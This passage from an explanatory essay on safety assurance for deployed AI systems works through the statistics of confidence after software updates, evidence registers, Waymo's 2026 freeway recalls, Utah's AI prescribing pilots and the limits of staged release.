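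Here $p_l$ is the floor of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. A's miles reduce the second term in the denominator but hardly affect the third, because an almost perfect A would have had a clean record anyway. Only B's own miles can remove the doubt about whether the update made the car worse. If $\phi$ is no greater than $1-\theta$, the method gives no confidence in B.

In the paper's example, A has driven 69 million miles without a death. Given 90% prior confidence that A is a hundred times safer than human drivers, that record is just enough to give 95% Bayesian confidence that A is at least as safe as they are. The middle column below is calculated from the formula.

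| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Confidence that B matches human drivers, before it has driven a mile | Further miles without a death to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0 |
| 99% | 94% | about 19 million |
| 80% | 74% | about 170 million |

A one-in-a-hundred doubt about the update therefore requires 19 million miles of driving. At Waymo's early 2026 rate of 17 million miles a month, driving them would take about five weeks, so a company that updates its software every month would never catch up.

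In the last row, B needs more miles than A did, despite A's good record. This is because the assessment of A started from a strong belief about its design, while the assessment of B starts only from the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. If an assessor can justify the strong belief for B directly, perhaps because the update left a simple, verified safety channel untouched, they would do better to start again from that belief.

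A longer record for A also helps only up to a point. With 99% confidence in the update, 93 million clean miles on A would be enough to cover B as well. Beyond about 14 billion, the formula would again require new miles on B, because such a record suggests that A is almost perfect, and that is when the update is most likely to have made things worse.

The same mathematics applies to one car in two cities. In both uses, the difficulty is justifying $\phi$. Developers can compare the two versions by replaying recorded drives, but the recordings contain only situations the fleet has already encountered.

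### Watching the right numbers

Crash counts are slow to reveal a change, so safety engineers also watch leading indicators, which are more frequent events that tend to come before harm. In the worked example, a fleet that drives a billion hours a year spends 0.1% of that time, or about 2,740 hours a day, with the monitor defeated. If the share rises to 0.15%, that becomes about 4,110 hours a day, and the maker can see the change within a day. Serious crashes rise only from about 0.69 to 0.83 a day, so the maker would need about a hundred days of crash counts to have a 50% chance of detecting the increase with 95% statistical confidence.

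An indicator is useful only while it tracks the danger. For example, if the maker counts driver-facing cameras that have gone dark, and drivers switch from covering the camera with tape to putting a photograph of an attentive face in front of it, the count falls while the risk grows.

The maker also has to decide in advance which reading will lead it to restrict the system, for the same reason that it sets the limit $T$ before testing. This threshold has to leave time to act, as with the one-month response window for misuse. Srivastava adds that when a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is in doubt, the operator must name a control that blocks the route to that harm, and that reducing the number of users is not enough. Offering the assistant to only a tenth of drivers would prevent nine-tenths of the crashes, but each remaining driver would be in as much danger as before.

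### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a medical device together with a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will test each one, and how the changes could affect benefits and risks. The maker can then release those changes without a new application, but must apply again for changes outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For example, a plan might let a company retrain software that finds strokes on brain scans, as long as the new version still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a set of test scans. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the provider defined at the first conformity assessment.

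Such a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. Repeated testing can also weaken it. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the maker tries 20 of them on fresh data, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The plan should therefore require the maker to report failed attempts too.

### Evidence with an expiry date

Srivastava proposes a register that treats evidence somewhat like food with a use-by date. Each entry names the claim it supports, the exact configuration and conditions of the test, the date, the owner and the remaining uncertainty. It also has a review date, sometimes a final expiry date, and a list of the components on which the evidence depends. When a component changes, the operator looks up the consequence:

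| Size of the change | If the evidence depends critically on the component | If the component is relevant to it | If the component is peripheral to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A person checks that the evidence still holds | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| Minor change | The operator repeats the test | A person checks | Nothing happens |
| Major change | The evidence no longer counts | The operator repeats the test | A person checks |

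Evidence awaiting a retest can support the existing permission to operate until a deadline, but it cannot support new decisions. If the evidence no longer counts, the claim it supported becomes unresolved again. Permission to operate cannot outlast the final expiry date of any evidence it depends on.

For the motorway assistant, a major retraining of the lane-keeping network would invalidate the crash records but not the theorem about emergency braking, which depends on the brakes and the distance sensor. The maker could keep the theorem and spend its money on new driving data.

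The scheme works only if people declare the right dependencies. If nobody recorded that the crash data depend on the map supplier, a change of supplier would appear to have no effect. Patches to a learned component are also hard to tell from major changes, since a small adjustment to the parameters can change behaviour unexpectedly. Many small patches can also add up to a large change. Srivastava does not model this accumulation but suggests that operators set a limit on the total change. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme in practice, presents the table as illustrative defaults, and lists hypotheses for others to test.

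### Waymo in closed lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026 shows how hard it is to know whether a fix has worked. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reviewed six events from April in which its cars drove past closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

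Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

The recall report describes what the new software does but gives no failure rate for it. Srivastava's principle that every intervention is a new claim applies to this update. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with closures without an error to show with 95% confidence that the updated cars wrongly enter fewer than one in a thousand.

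The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November, and that the next day a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

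On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department as noting that the incidents followed the corrective actions taken after 18 May. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide.

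On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which according to Rivers appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns police directing traffic at intersections, and Waymo had already completed the update for it on 6 November. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. It had no final fix as of 30 November, so the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. Before they can return to freeways in California, the department wants sufficient evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It has not published a numerical threshold for that evidence.

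As Waymo points out, none of the 11 closed-lane incidents involved a collision or an injury. But with so few incidents, the collision rate in such incidents could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because the company measured it on surface streets.

The restrictions worked well because Waymo could take every car off the freeway at once, which completely blocked the route to harm. Nobody can do that with human drivers who ignore cones. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving within a day of the Bay Area incidents, but on November 9 its cars were still on freeways after eight incidents in about five weeks. If the company had committed in June to pausing after the first incursion that followed the fix, freeway driving would probably have stopped weeks earlier.

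### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a more gradual release. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla Health twelve months of relief from certain state rules and states that this is not an endorsement. Nolla's AI writes initial acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

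If the physicians find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate at 95% statistical confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 3.0\%\quad\text{after 100 patients,}\qquad 1-0.05^{1/500}\approx 0.6\%\quad\text{after 500.}$$

When physicians stop checking prescriptions in advance, the AI could still be making errors for up to one patient in 34 (2.9%). When they stop checking every case, it could still be making errors for up to one in 167 (0.6%). A single observed error would raise these bounds to about 4.7% and 0.9%.

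These bounds also assume that the physicians notice every error. If they miss half, the true bounds are about twice as high. Srivastava would credit such review only after measuring how many planted errors the physicians catch at a realistic workload. Updating the AI halfway through would weaken the evidence further, because earlier and later patients would have used different versions.

Small groups of patients are a bigger problem. Suppose that one patient in a hundred is pregnant and that the list includes retinoid creams, which doctors generally avoid in pregnancy. Only about five of the 500 patients would be pregnant. Even if all five decisions were correct, the error rate in that group could be as high as 45%. Nolla could deal with this before release by adding a fixed rule that sends every pregnant patient to a physician and testing that rule on thousands of invented cases.

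For most patients, the likely harm is a few weeks of irritated skin or a treatment that doesn't work, so the stages seem reasonable. They would be much too short for a drug that could stop someone's heart. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes an earlier Utah pilot in which an AI renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then sample about 10%. If they find no errors in the first 250, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2%. With a 10% sample, they would see an error that affects one renewal in 1,000 only about once in 10,000 renewals.

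### Learning at whose risk?

The Utah Department of Commerce defends its programme as a way to gather data on AI's real-world impact in a controlled setting before making policy. The argument has merit because some evidence can be gathered only once a system is in use. Patients, for example, may describe their skin differently to an app than to a doctor. Waiting also prolongs people's exposure to risk when the new system would replace a more dangerous one.

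The objection is that real people bear a risk that nobody has yet shown to be acceptable. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the renewal pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Some people, such as a road worker behind a row of cones, did not agree to take part in a trial, whereas an acne patient can at least choose to see a doctor instead.

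Regulators can use the $3/p$ rule to help decide between these positions. Under this rule, a maker needs about $3N$ cases without a harm to show that the harm happens in fewer than one case in $N$. If the true rate is exactly one in $N$, the harm will happen three times on average in that many cases, whether $N$ is a hundred or a billion. Before relying on staged release, a regulator can therefore ask whether three instances of the harm would be acceptable in exchange for the evidence.

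Three rashes would clearly be acceptable. Three deaths in 275 million miles may be, because human drivers would have caused about as many over the same distance. Cars with ten times the human death rate would also cause a death early, after about nine million miles on average. But if an AI model helped someone start an epidemic that would not otherwise have happened, no avoided deaths would offset the harm, and even one such epidemic would be far too many.

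Staged release is also a poor way to learn about harms that appear late, because the number of users can grow long before the first warning. The sedative thalidomide was sold in West Germany from 1957 until late 1961, by which time it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. A twelve-month pilot could miss such an effect, since a child conceived in its sixth month would be born after it ended.

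Increasing the number of users slowly gives no warning of a fault that affects every copy at once if the triggering event, such as a flood, comes only after everyone has the system. A developer also cannot learn from a first stage and then withdraw the system if the release is permanent, as when it publishes a model's weights.

For all these harms, the evidence must come before release, or the maker must remove the system's ability to cause them. Srivastava's proposal for AI agents allows a middle course. It groups actions by how hard they are to undo, and an operator chooses the group at which a person must start approving each action. A refund agent could learn on the job by drafting replies and issuing store credit that the shop can cancel, while a person still approves every bank transfer.
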